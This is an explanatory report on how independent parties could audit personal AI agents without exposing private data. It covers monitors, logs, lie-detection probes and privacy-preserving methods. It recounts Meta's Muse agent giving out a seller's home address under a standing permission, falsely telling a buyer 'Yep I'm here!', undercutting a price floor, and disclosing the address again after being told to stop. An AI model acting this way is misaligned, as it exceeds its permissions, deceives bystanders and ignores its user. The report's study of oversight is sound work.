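# Decentralised oversight of AI agents that act on personal data

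## What is a personal AI agent, and what would it mean to decentralise its oversight?

A personal AI agent is an AI system that acts for one person, using their accounts and data. It can read their email, keep their calendar, answer messages in their name and pay with their card. The company that runs the agent, its provider, normally also holds the activity log, which records what the agent read, decided, sent and did. In an audit, someone checks the agent's behaviour against a stated standard and reports the result. Under decentralised oversight, several independent parties can carry out audits, including governments, commercial auditors, universities, non-profits and users.

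Oversight is difficult because the evidence is private. Judging whether an agent behaved well requires knowing what was in the inbox, what the user asked for, and what the agent sent to whom. Each additional person who examines this information gains access to someone's correspondence and could leak it.

### How such an agent works

A language model on its own produces text. A chatbot passes the model a question and displays the answer. In an agent, a program runs the model in a loop. The program gives the model a goal, the model proposes an action (such as searching the mailbox, opening a web page or sending a reply), and the program carries it out and returns the result so that the model can propose the next one. The loop can continue when the user isn't looking, according to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026). In an example from SecurityWeek's *Meta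 Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy*, a chatbot helps you draft an email, whereas an agent can read a colleague's message, work out what you might want to say and send it.

The user connects accounts for the loop to act on. An agent with read access to a mailbox can summarise it, and one with write access can also send from it. Even read access may expose more than the user expects. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told the Associated Press that an agent with access to a credit card account takes in the whole transaction history within seconds. Disconnecting the account afterwards does not undo what the agent has already taken in.

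The agent keeps some of what passes through the loop in memory. Frazier and Joseph (2025), in *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions*, describe memories as discrete inferences about the user, which the system stores as ordinary text and supplies to the model as context for later requests. They also ask how a user would discover and correct a wrong inference that the agent drew from a conversation with somebody else. That question matters because memories are rarely about the user alone. For example, *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta's launch announcement for its agent, advertises that Muse can remember the dietary restrictions of a user's friends before it sends out dinner invitations.

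The last part is permission. Before an action takes effect, a rule has to allow it, block it or refer it to the user. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, a help page for connected apps, lists options from approving a single action to "Always allow", which lets supported future actions go ahead without further prompts. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide*, which covers a browser extension, also distinguishes approving one action from giving a website standing permission, and calls approving one action the safest option.

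Requiring the user to approve every action is safest, but tiresome. Meta executives acknowledged to the news site Axios that people who must approve every small action may start approving by reflex, at which point the approvals protect nobody. Muse therefore asks for approval of more sensitive actions and proceeds with lower-risk ones the user has already authorised, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). This seems a sensible compromise, but much then depends on which actions the provider classes as sensitive and on how well the user understood a permission granted weeks earlier.

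### The products of late 2026

Meta announced Muse on 8 September 2026, and OpenAI announced its "dots" on 29 September. Anthropic introduced Claude Duet on 21 October, according to *Your eDiscovery Playbook Should Account For Employees’ AI Agents* (2026), a briefing for employers by the law firm Arnold & Porter. The briefing groups these products with Google's Gemini Spark as "always-on" agents, which run in the provider's cloud, check the connected accounts through the day and usually ask before they send a message or make a payment.

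Muse is the mass-market product among them. Most of what people need from it is free, and it drew millions of downloads within weeks, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push*. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) lists the accounts that Muse connects to. OpenAI released dots first to paying subscribers, and an analyst quoted in CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* thought they were aimed more at professionals than at everyday consumers. Each dot has its own browser and can delegate work to other agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI unveils autonomous agents days after Australia apology* (2026). When it has no assigned task, it does research through read-only connections, a restriction that Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents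 that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) describes as a safety measure.

| Product | Where it runs | What it can reach | When it asks the user | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse (Meta) | A virtual machine for each user in Meta's cloud | Email, calendar, finance, health, fitness and smart-home apps; the web | Before sensitive actions such as sending an email or buying something | Meta; SiliconANGLE |
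| dots (OpenAI) | A cloud computer for each dot | More than 4,000 apps; the web | As the user's own rules require; always before changing passwords or permanently deleting data | Business Standard; Digital Trends |
| Claude Duet (Anthropic) | Largely in the provider's cloud | The apps a user has connected to Claude, from a choice of thousands | Before sending messages, paying, signing documents or deleting information | Arnold & Porter |

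These are mostly the companies' own descriptions, and what an agent can access in use may differ. Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.* magazine, reported that Muse had watched the notifications on his Mac, including those for private messages, without his permission. A Meta spokesman replied that the integration is entirely opt-in and requires users to switch on two separate settings. Aten said he had not granted those permissions, and the exchange ended there, according to the Los Angeles Times. Checking a log of the permissions on his Mac could probably have settled the dispute in minutes.

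Where the agent runs largely determines who could produce such a log. Suppose an agent sends one work email and one private email. Arnold & Porter point out that each message is saved in its own account's sent folder, but the record of the agent having sent both is in the user's account with the provider, along with the instructions, drafts, memory and approvals. Meta says that Muse shows its user a complete audit trail of what it has done and plans to do. Meta's policies forbid the company to look inside a user's virtual machine, but David Singleton, an engineering vice-president, conceded to *Wired* that it technically could, as SiliconANGLE reported. So both the user and the provider, which built the agent, are in a position to see the record.

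### The keyboard sale

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, listed a used keyboard on Facebook Marketplace for CA$15. As an experiment, he let Muse, an AI agent, handle the sale and gave it an "always allow" permission over his Marketplace profile. The profile already contained his address as the pickup location, in what KSL, a Utah news outlet, describes as a template for the agent's replies to prospective buyers.

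Muse accepted a buyer's offer, which Robb later called a lowball, then gave out the address and arranged a pickup. The buyer said he would come between 8 and 10 that evening. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reconstructs the rest from screenshots that Robb posted. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 pm, but Robb wasn't home and didn't know anyone was coming. At 9:27 Robb's account sent an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!" At 9:38 the buyer left and gave Robb a negative rating. TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* reports that the buyer had driven half an hour to get there.

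Robb found out late that night, when Muse sent him a summary. By then it had also sent the buyer an apology from Robb's account. Robb told it never to agree to a pickup again without asking him, and it replied that it wouldn't do so again. On another of his listings, Muse apparently indicated that he would take $100 less than his minimum. Meta acknowledged the pricing error to the Associated Press and said nothing more about it.

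Meta told Robb that the agent disclosed his address because of the permissions he had granted. He had assumed that the agent would check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer, whatever the setting was called. In *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home*, a post for the security company Malwarebytes, Arntz (2026) gives a slightly different explanation, that an agent may treat permission to reply automatically as permission to share sensitive information or to commit its user to a meeting. If Meta is right, the software did what the setting allowed, and any fault lies in how Meta presented the setting. If Arntz is right, the model treated a narrow permission as a broad one. The remedies would differ, but the public evidence is not enough to establish which explanation is correct. NDTV Profit notes that neither the screenshots nor Robb's account explains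 why the agent acted as it did.

Meta runs a second agent, the Sentinel, on the same virtual machine as Muse, and says that nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless the Sentinel approves it. The Sentinel looks for an existing policy that authorises the action and asks the user if it finds none. If that description is accurate, the Sentinel approved the message containing the address, presumably because the "always allow" permission authorised it. This is an inference, because Meta has not published the record.

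The permission may account for the address, but it does not make "Yep I'm here!" true, and it hardly covers going below a price floor that the user had set. Someone checking this agent would need to test whether it stayed within its permissions, followed instructions, told other people the truth, and informed its user in time for him to act.

Robb's case is useful because it is unusually well documented, down to the minute. It doesn't show how often such things happen, because he tries out gadgets for an audience, and a sale that Muse handled properly would not have made the news.

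### Whose data, and who answers for it

Data-protection law defines personal data as any information about an identifiable person. Here, that includes Robb's address, the buyer's name and messages, and the fact that the buyer was standing outside a certain building at 9:15 pm.

The controller is the body that decides why and how personal data is used, and is responsible for that use. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf. When a business buys an agent from a vendor, the vendor is almost always a processor, according to a guide for companies on the legal site Mondaq (2026). Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, the vendor becomes a controller if it uses the data outside the contract, for instance to train its models. A personal agent has no business customer between the provider and the user. The provider decides how memory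 works and how long records last, and Meta may use what people ask its models unless they opt out. For decisions of that kind, the provider looks like the controller. The user's role is less clear, since the user chooses the tasks and connects the accounts.

Purpose limitation is the rule that data collected for one purpose may not be used for an incompatible one. According to Mondaq, agents strain this rule when they train on customers' records and when their persistent memory carries personal data from one task into the next. How the rule applies to the keyboard sale is less obvious. Robb supplied his address so that buyers would know where to collect things, and a buyer received it. But he meant a buyer whose offer he had accepted himself, and nothing in the reports suggests that the template contained that condition.

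I think data minimisation, the rule that a task should use no more personal data than it needs, belongs here because it applies more clearly to this case.

An agent does not need to share a street address to haggle over a CA$15 keyboard. It could settle the price first and release the address only once the seller had confirmed the sale. But makers have a commercial incentive to give agents wide and continuing access, because agents are most valuable to them that way.

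These rules also protect bystanders, people whose data the agent handles although they are not its users. Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, told the Associated Press that an agent reading your inbox also reads what friends and family sent you, whether or not they agreed to it. The keyboard buyer was a bystander too. He had no settings screen, and he may not have known that he was bargaining with software. Publicity left him slightly worse off, because the press coverage gives his first name, while the screenshots hide Robb's address. The evidence that let outsiders examine the agent was partly his, and nobody reports having asked his permission to share it.

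### Four things that can be decentralised

People call an arrangement "decentralised" when it spreads any of four roles across several parties: running the agent, holding the data, auditing, and imposing penalties.

Each provider in the table runs its own agent. People can instead run an agent themselves, such as the open-source OpenClaw, but this does not guarantee that the agent will behave well. According to Axios, Summer Yue, who works at Meta, posted that an OpenClaw agent had deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email.

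Data can also sit with the provider or under the user's control, for example in a personal data store that gives agents limited and revocable access. The right to audit an agent is separate from control of the data. In the products of late 2026, users can inspect their own audit trail, providers can inspect what their policies allow, and a university or consumer group can see only what the user or provider chooses to share.

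Regulators and courts usually impose penalties, but an auditor without that power can still publish its findings. It isn't obvious which country's regulator would have handled the keyboard case, since Meta had launched Muse only in the United States and Robb lives in Toronto. The only penalty the reports record is the negative rating the buyer gave Robb.

Meta's own plans show that one of these four can change without the others. The company announced Muse Confidential VM for later in 2026. In this version, a key that only the user holds encrypts the whole virtual machine, and Meta says that even Meta cannot get in. That would move control of the data from the provider to the user and improve privacy. But if Robb had been using it in September, Meta would still have built and operated both Muse and the Sentinel. No outside body would have gained a right to inspect either of them, and no authority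 would have gained a power to fine anyone. With the same template and the same standing permission, the address would have reached the same buyer on the same evening. Investigating afterwards would, if anything, have been harder, because Meta could no longer have opened the record and investigators would have depended on Robb's willingness to share it.

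## What does an auditor need to see?

An auditor investigating the keyboard sale could start with Meta's public help pages. If those weren't enough, the auditor could run tests with invented accounts, check the labels that mark an agent's messages as coming from software, read logs of what the agent did, and finally read Matt Robb's messages. A careful auditor would stop at the least intrusive evidence that answers the question, and so would need to know which faults each kind of evidence can reveal.

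### Published terms and invented accounts

An auditor can compare a provider's terms and policies with the product without intruding on anyone's privacy, and this can expose a fault. When Meta launched Muse, Axios reported that permissions could be limited to a particular task, service, transaction or period of time. Robb says he saw two options for his Marketplace messages, "Allow One Time" and "Allow Always", according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), a blog post relaying the Guardian's reporting. Anyone with a new account could check whether that screen offers anything narrower.

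The terms may also have gaps. Meta gives sending an email and buying something as examples of actions that need the user's approval, but these don't settle whether giving out an address in a chat also needs it. An auditor could notice this without knowing that Robb existed, but could not tell from the terms whether Muse would give out an address.

An auditor can learn a little more by inspecting the software. PPC Land's *meta puts an ai agent that buys things inside whatsapp us only* reports that an independent inspection of Muse's client code, the part that runs on the user's device, found three ways of paying for a purchase. Such an inspection shows what the agent can do, but someone has to run the agent to find out when it does it.

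In a test with invented accounts, the auditor makes up a seller, a keyboard, an address and several buyers, then watches how the agent handles the sale. The auditor can publish everything because none of the people are real. Robb ran a rough version of this test with his real address. After the failed sale, he told Muse to stop giving the address out and asked friends to check whether it still did. "And it literally gave my address out to five people," he told the Guardian. No policy document could have shown that the instruction had failed. Bot Mutiny does not say how many friends tried, so the five could be all of them or a small fraction.

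A test on an invented account will miss faults that depend on years of correspondence or on many memories of the owner, because the agent has neither to work with. The agent may also behave differently if the model detects that the inbox is fake. Fake sales don't show how often the fault affects real users, however many the auditor runs.

### Labels, monitors and logs

The buyer told the Guardian he thought he was talking to Robb the whole time. Robb said the agent was "almost imitating me". He had assumed that Meta would mark the agent's messages, since it owns Marketplace and Messenger as well as Muse.

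*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines three ways to learn where, why, how and by whom agents are used. One is a mark of this kind, called an agent identifier. When an agent sends a request to another company's software, the identifier could be an extra line in the request's header. Its designer has to decide which outputs carry it, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that some agent was involved.

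An identifier for a particular agent could link to an "agent card", which might list test results for the underlying model, the agent's permissions and goals, and the people and companies responsible for it. If members of the public reported a scam, a regulator could find the card and ask the deployer (the company operating the agent) to investigate or shut the agent down.

A label would have shown the buyer that "Yep I'm here!" came from software, and he might have asked to hear from Robb himself before driving half an hour. It would not have shown him that Robb knew nothing about the sale. An identifier also reveals personal data, because everyone who can read a card that names the user learns that this person uses an agent, and perhaps what for.

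Real-time monitoring is the second measure. A program checks the agent's actions as they happen and flags or blocks those that break a rule. It does not need to store anything, so it can intrude less on privacy than a log, but an outside auditor then has no record to examine later. The program also has to decide immediately, so Chan and colleagues think it is best suited to clear rules, such as limits on tools, caps on use and bans on leaking sensitive information. Meta's Sentinel, which approves what Muse sends out, is such a monitor, so it can let a message through because the user gave a permission they misunderstood.

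Activity logs, the third measure, do leave a record. They can hold anything from occasional summaries to every input and output, and both the deployer and the services that the agent uses can keep them. If two companies each kept a log, an auditor could compare the two. In Robb's case, Meta ran the agent, the marketplace and the messaging service, so it would have kept both logs.

Resolving the dispute over the address requires a log. When Robb asked Muse what had happened, it replied that on 24 September he had given the pickup location and separately approved automatic replies. It said it had "incorrectly treated those two things as permission" to put the address into replies to buyers. This account fits Arntz's explanation, that the agent stretched a narrow permission, better than Meta's. David Singleton of Meta said the company had investigated similar reports and consistently found that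 Muse followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission.

None of this settles the matter. A language model generated Muse's reply afterwards, when the user asked for an explanation, so the reply may not match what happened. Singleton's remark was about other cases. The auditor would probably need only a log showing the wording and time of each permission and the rule under which the Sentinel passed the address, not any of Robb's other conversations.

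Chan and colleagues suggest limiting both the detail and the number of records that each party can see. A researcher who wants to know how often Muse gives out addresses needs only totals. Someone investigating Robb's complaint needs his identifiable record, which the holder could release on request, for a stated reason and perhaps with a third party's approval. Storage time is harder to limit because some harms appear only after an agent has stopped running, so the logs may have to outlast it. A store of old logs would also attract thieves.

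### When the agent runs on the user's own machine

All three measures are easiest when a company operates the agent, because that company already sees the agent's inputs and outputs. If Robb had run OpenClaw on his own computer, no company would have operated it.

Users would then have to attach identifiers themselves. Chan and colleagues propose free, open-source tools for this, with independent bodies certifying the identifiers. They base the idea on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free security certificates to websites. Users have little reason to attach identifiers unless they need them, so services could refuse agents without a recognised one. An agent could get around the refusal by clicking through the ordinary website as a person would.

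The services that the agent contacts would do most of the monitoring and logging. Each service sees only its own part, so a bank sees the payment but not the email that led to it. The full record exists only on the user's machine, if the user keeps one. Companies that rent out computing power could spot very large deployments and ask for proof that the customer has adopted the measures, but they would never notice one agent on a laptop.

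Chan and colleagues concede that these measures could cause harm. If agents do much of what people now do themselves, information about an agent reveals a great deal about its user, and governments or deployers could use it for surveillance. A handful of firms supply most rented computing power, so monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society, and poor security at those firms could let attackers in. If useful services admit only certified agents from approved deployers, people will feel pressured to use those deployers, including ones that log far more than they should.

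For these reasons, the paper does not recommend adopting the measures immediately. It suggests starting with voluntary standards, requiring identifiers only for high-risk services, and perhaps giving business uses priority over personal ones. The keyboard sale would be a low priority under this approach, even though it sent a stranger to someone's home.

### Reading the whole conversation

A log would show that the message "Yep I'm here!" was sent at 9:27, but an auditor would have to know where Robb was to tell that it was false. His calendar might show this, and so might the buyer's half of the chat. *Ένας αγοραστής στην πόρτα*, a column in the Cypriot newspaper Politis, reports that the buyer sent a photograph of the entrance. An auditor can tell that Muse went below a price floor only by comparing the offer with Robb's instructions. Detecting faults of this kind requires the full transcript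 and some of the user's context, which is the most intrusive evidence of all.

The auditor also needs a standard to judge the transcript against. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) used the agent's own system prompt, the standing instructions written by its designers. The agent was a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o that guided young adults through four days of reflection on their careers, not a personal agent with access to accounts.

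The transcripts came from a randomised trial in which participants either talked to the chatbot or answered nearly the same questions in an online form. The trial ran once with students and once with a larger national sample. In the larger study, those who talked to the chatbot ended up somewhat less committed to their career plans and more doubtful than those who filled in the form. To find out why, Nepal and colleagues examined all 17,930 conversation turns, from 185 participants.

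Two people first coded 200 turns by hand, marking, for example, whether the chatbot had praised the participant or challenged a plan. The researchers then tested several language models against these codes and labelled everything with the models that matched well enough.

In the larger study, the chatbot mostly kept to the rules that anyone could check by counting. It stayed within its two-sentence limit in 72% of replies and used the scripted ending in 98% of sessions across the four days. It was much worse at following the rules about manner. Its designers had told it not to "automatically validate everything the user says", yet it praised or reassured participants in 51.7% of its turns, or roughly a third if brief openers such as "Great" are excluded. They had also asked for gently challenging questions, but it challenged participants in 1.2% of turns. In the student study, where the prompt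 did not ask for challenge, the rate was 1.1%.

The chatbot did not always follow its rules, even those that could be checked by counting. The student version had instructions to ask one question at a time, but about 40% of its turns contained several. Compliance with the two-sentence limit also fell during a session, from 82% of early replies to 62% of those after the fifteenth turn, so an auditor who read only the openings would have overestimated it.

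The chatbot may have done harm by following one of its instructions. Its system prompt told it to get participants to settle on a goal or a next step. When people hesitated, it usually asked again, and those it pressed most often reported the most doubt at the end. Of 32 associations with the final survey, only this one remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The trial randomly assigned people to the chatbot or the form, but it did not randomise how often the chatbot pressed them, so the chatbot may have pressed some people more because they were already undecided. If the pressing did cause the doubt, an audit that checked only whether the chatbot followed its system prompt would have approved the harmful behaviour.

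These results come from one model, used in 2025, and newer models may follow instructions about manner better. It should still be useful to write rules that someone can check. For example, an auditor can check "Do not send the street address until the seller has accepted the offer" from a log with the address blacked out, whereas checking "Respect the user's privacy" would lead to arguments about what respect means.

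An ethics board approved the trial, and the researchers scanned every turn for direct identifiers and found none. Schools, employers and relatives' first names could still identify someone, so the researchers paraphrased the conversations instead of quoting them. They state that verbatim transcripts do not leave the research team, but to label the text they sent it, without participant identifiers, to commercial language models through a service called OpenRouter. OpenRouter's policy is not to store prompts, and the model companies' terms rule out training on the text and typically limit storage to 30 days. Even this careful audit therefore gave several more companies brief access to the conversations. A personal agent's transcripts would be much harder to anonymise, because an inbox contains many other people's names.

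### Can access to the model replace personal data?

An auditor who can see inside the model may need fewer conversations. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how far one auditing resource can substitute for another. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor and varied the resources it had.

Access ranged from the model's final answer, to its numerical confidence in that answer, to its hidden layers (the calculations between input and output). The researchers measured data by the number of queries or transcripts, and compute by the size of the probe. They ran each combination of access, data and compute 64 times. When two combinations reached the same accuracy, an auditor could substitute one resource for another.

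The probe had three tasks: estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, which is prone to error; detecting when developers passed off the response to one input as the response to another; and detecting lies by language models. For the last two tasks, the score is the chance that the probe ranks a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

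| Audit question | Models tested | Effect of more data | Effect of more access |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far apart are predictions for two groups? | 1,650 small classifiers | Cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Cut it by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Did the developer swap the response? | 1,500 small classifiers | Helped up to about 100 queries per model | Score stuck at about 0.50 with the final answer alone; confidence added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first 0.05 |
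| Is the reply a lie? | Four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters | Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts added 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | One hidden layer added 0.13; each further layer added 0.01 or less |

Larger probes helped with the gap between groups but made little difference elsewhere. For swapped responses, no amount of data or compute helped a probe that saw only the final answer, so relying on answers that a provider supplies is risky.

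The lie-detection result bears most directly on privacy. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to the hidden layers, the probe scored 0.90. With one hidden layer, it scored 0.92 on 100 transcripts and 0.98 on 3,000. If the same held for personal agents, a provider that opened one hidden layer of its model could show an auditor 2,900 fewer conversations. Providers resist such access because it may reveal trade secrets, so protecting those secrets can mean less privacy for users.

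That result may well not generalise. The probes had been trained on models instructed to lie, and when Goyal and colleagues tested them on other kinds of lie, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. On one kind, they did no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts sometimes lowered the score, probably because the probe had overfitted to the lies in its training data. The experiment also used benchmark conversations, and the paper mentions deployment logs only as a possible addition in later work.

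A further problem is that a lie detector might find nothing wrong with "Yep I'm here!", though anyone who knew Robb was out would see the fault at once. In these experiments, a lie is roughly a false statement by a model that otherwise gives the right answer. TechRadar reported that Muse later told Robb it should stop its automatic replies from claiming he was home when it couldn't verify this. If that is accurate, the agent didn't know where he was when it said he was home.

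### How many tasks must an auditor check?

Suppose an agent commits a certain fault in a proportion *p* of its tasks, and an auditor examines *n* tasks chosen at random. The chance that none of them has the fault is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fault, the auditor needs this to be at most 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ≈ 3/*p* when *p* is small, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

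An auditor needs to see about 300 tasks to detect a fault that occurs in one task out of 100, and about 30,000 to detect one that occurs in one out of 10,000. Even the rarer fault would occur 300 times a day if each of the 3 million Muse downloads reported by the Guardian accounted for one task a day.

An auditor who checks 30,000 tasks and finds no fault can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about one in 10,000, but cannot say that it is zero. Measuring the rate takes more data than detecting a fault. If the true rate is one in 10,000, a sample of 30,000 tasks contains three faults on average, but the count will often be anywhere from one to six, so the auditor's estimate could easily be a third of the true rate or double it.

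The figure 3/*p* rests on two optimistic assumptions. The first is that the auditor recognises every fault. If the evidence reveals only half of them, the auditor needs twice as many tasks, or about 60,000 in this example. An auditor with bare logs might therefore have to look at more people's records than one with full transcripts, though it would see less of each person's record. The second is that the tasks are independent. Muse's five further disclosures of Robb's address all came from one account after one instruction, so they are closer to one observation than to five. Thirty thousand tasks from 300 heavy users would be much weaker evidence about Muse than one task from each of 30,000 people.

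An auditor can use invented accounts to test large numbers of tasks without exposing anyone, but these tests cover only situations the auditor has thought of. Finding rare faults in real use requires examining real tasks. One auditor could collect them all, several could pool their samples, or software could check them without showing them to anybody. In a sample of Marketplace sales, each task would also involve at least one buyer who never agreed to take part.

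## Can an agent be audited without anyone reading private data?

An auditor can find out how often an agent breaks a precise rule without reading anyone's messages, as long as someone has kept an accurate record. Some methods hide a user from the auditor but not from the provider, while others hide the records from both. To compare them, it helps to consider how an auditor would use each one to count the users whose home address an agent gave out before they had accepted an offer.

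### Differential privacy

Suppose Meta told auditors that Muse had done this to 31 users. Matt Robb then deleted his account, and the total fell to 30. Anyone who saw both numbers would know that Robb was one of the 31. Differential privacy prevents this inference by adding random noise to each published answer.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. Two datasets *x* and *x*′ are adjacent if adding or removing one record turns one into the other. A randomised procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for all adjacent datasets and every set of outcomes *E*,

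Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*].

(A common looser version adds a tiny constant, δ, to the right-hand side.) In words, any published result would have been almost as likely without your record. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.5, the factor e^ε is about 1.65, so someone who thought it 50% likely that the count included Robb could become at most 62% sure. At ε = 5, they could become more than 99% sure.

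For a count, the usual noise comes from the Laplace distribution, whose density at *z* is proportional to e^(−ε|*z*|). One record changes the count by at most 1, and shifting the density by 1 changes its value at any point by at most a factor of e^ε, the most the definition allows. The standard deviation of the noise is √2/ε, or about 2.8 when ε = 0.5.

Privacy weakens when many auditors question the same records. Each answer carries fresh noise, so ten auditors who ask the same question can average their answers and cancel much of it. In the worst case their ε values add up, so ten questions at ε = 0.5 each give a total of 5. To keep the total at 0.5, each auditor can use only 0.05.

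| Arrangement | ε per answer | Total ε | Standard deviation of the noise | 95% range of answers if the true count is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 24 to 36 |
| Ten auditors with no joint limit | 0.5 | 5 | 2.8 | 24 to 36 |
| Ten auditors sharing 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 28 | −30 to 90 |

In the last arrangement, the noise is too large for the count to be useful. Giving all ten the same noisy answer would require less noise for the same privacy, because reusing a published answer reveals nothing new. But the ten would have to agree on the question, and they would all depend on whoever calculated the answer.

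The noise doesn't grow with the number of records, so it distorts results less in large samples. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by Zaccour and colleagues in which fairness measurements stayed reliable at an ε of about 0.5 with 1,000 people, or about 0.05 with more than 5,000. Rare faults require far larger samples. If one task in 10,000 has a fault, a sample of 30,000 would be expected to contain three, too few to distinguish from the noise at ε = 0.5. An auditor would want about 300,000 tasks, enough to expect 30 faults.

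What counts as a record also matters. If each of Muse's five disclosures of Robb's address to his friends is a separate record, removing Robb changes the count by five, and his protection weakens from ε = 0.5 to ε = 2.5. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) describes the same problem with chat logs, where one person's many conversations can affect several published statistics. Counting each user once solves the problem for users, but not for a buyer who haggled with eight sellers' agents and so appears in eight users' records.

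Somebody must still hold the raw data and add the noise, and for a personal agent that is normally the provider. Differential privacy can hide Robb from auditors and the public, but not from Meta. The auditors also have to trust Meta to count honestly, because the noise can hide a small lie. If the true count were 30 and Meta reported 26, nobody else could tell whether Meta had lied or the noise had lowered the count.

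### Secure multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation can be used to audit an agent without any single party seeing all the data. For example, He and colleagues, who surveyed job seekers about how they feel about such methods, describe a version that checks whether a hiring algorithm discriminates. It codes each applicant's sensitive attribute as a number *x*, draws a random number *r*, and forms two shares, *x* + *r* and *x* − *r*. One share goes to the hiring company and the other to a trusted third party. Either share on its own looks random, but half their sum is *x*.

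This method suits evidence that the provider lacks. Using it to hide an activity log from the provider would be pointless, since the provider already has the log. Suppose people who run the open-source agent OpenClaw on their own computers want to know how often it gives out addresses too early. Each user's *x* is 1 if this happened to them and 0 if it didn't, and their computer sends one share of *x* to a university and the other to a consumer group.

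Suppose the first user has *x* = 1 and *r* = 47, which gives shares of 48 and −46. The second has *x* = 0 and *r* = −12, which gives −12 and 12. The university adds its shares and gets 36, while the consumer group gets −34. They exchange only these totals. The sum is 2, and half of that is 1, so one of the two agents broke the rule, but neither organisation knows which. Real systems draw *r* from an enormous range, so the size of a share reveals nothing about *x*.

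Companies can combine confidential data in the same way. The Boston Women's Workforce Council uses multi-party computation to measure gender and racial wage gaps without any participant revealing its private data (He et al.). Providers that refuse to publish their own fault rates might agree to contribute them to an industry total.

The users have to trust the university and the consumer group not to combine their shares, which would expose everyone's data. They also have to trust whoever splits the data. In the hiring scheme, this is the third party, which receives the applicant's answer before dividing it. Splitting the data on the user's device avoids the need to trust a separate party with the splitting. The arithmetic does not reveal whether a participant has entered 0 when the truth is 1.

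Because the method adds no noise, the result is exact, which He and colleagues count as an advantage when samples are small. But an exact total brings back the problem of the 31 users, so a sensitive total needs noise as well. Simple sums are already practical. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes a service that combines cryptographic aggregation with protected hardware, so that Google can obtain only anonymised totals. Judging whole conversations would require running a language model on secret shares, which takes far more computation than adding the shares.

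### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor where a program can read private data without people seeing it. According to slides for a Google talk on the USENIX website, the processor keeps what happens inside the enclave secret even from an operator with full control of the machine. Before any data goes in, the chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program it has loaded. The user's device can compare the attestation with published code and release the key to the data only if the two match. The program then processes the data and sends out the result.

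Google has built an analysis system of this kind, described in Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use*. A language model called a "data expert" runs inside the enclave and answers set questions about each interaction, such as whether the user is frustrated. The system applies differential privacy before any totals leave the enclave. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying system, in which users' devices limit the processing steps that their data may go through. Outsiders can rebuild the program from Google's published code and confirm that it matches the one the chip identifies. The project was still active in June 2026, when Tandon presented it at a conference (*Toward Provably Private Insights into AI Use*, 2026).

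An auditor could put the question about addresses to such a data expert. For now, companies mostly use enclaves to run AI services rather than to check them. InfoQ (2025) groups Google's Private AI Compute with Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's Private Processing, all of which move AI work to the cloud while shielding the user's data. Google's version encrypts memory and isolates it from the host computer, according to the company's technical brief. This protects the user from the provider, but it doesn't show whether an agent told a buyer the truth. Meta's announced Muse Confidential VM has the same limitation, unless users can let an auditor's program run inside it.

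Users must trust the chip's manufacturer, and InfoQ reports a reader's warning that researchers have published ways of attacking enclaves. Somebody competent also has to read the code, because an attestation shows which program ran but not whether its test was sensible. It also doesn't show whether the operator gave the program every record.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To use one in an audit, the provider first publishes a commitment, which is a short cryptographic fingerprint of the activity log that would no longer match if anyone changed the log. The auditor writes a rule as a program. For example, the rule might require every message containing the seller's address to come after an entry in which the seller accepts an offer. The provider runs the program on the log and produces a proof that the log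 with that fingerprint passes. The auditor can verify the proof without seeing any messages.

The auditor therefore doesn't have to trust the provider's calculation. But the provider could have left something out of the log before committing to it. Committing frequently, say every hour, would leave less time to alter the log, but it can't stop the agent's software from omitting an event in the first place. A program must also be able to apply the rule mechanically, so a proof could cover the address but not whether Muse was polite to the buyer.

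Audits that don't require anyone to read private data are still proposals, and they concern AI models rather than personal agents' logs. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) discusses two from 2024, one by South and colleagues and one by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues. Both would let a company prove facts about a model while keeping the model secret. Both also assume that the company sees the whole audit, which creates another problem, explained below.

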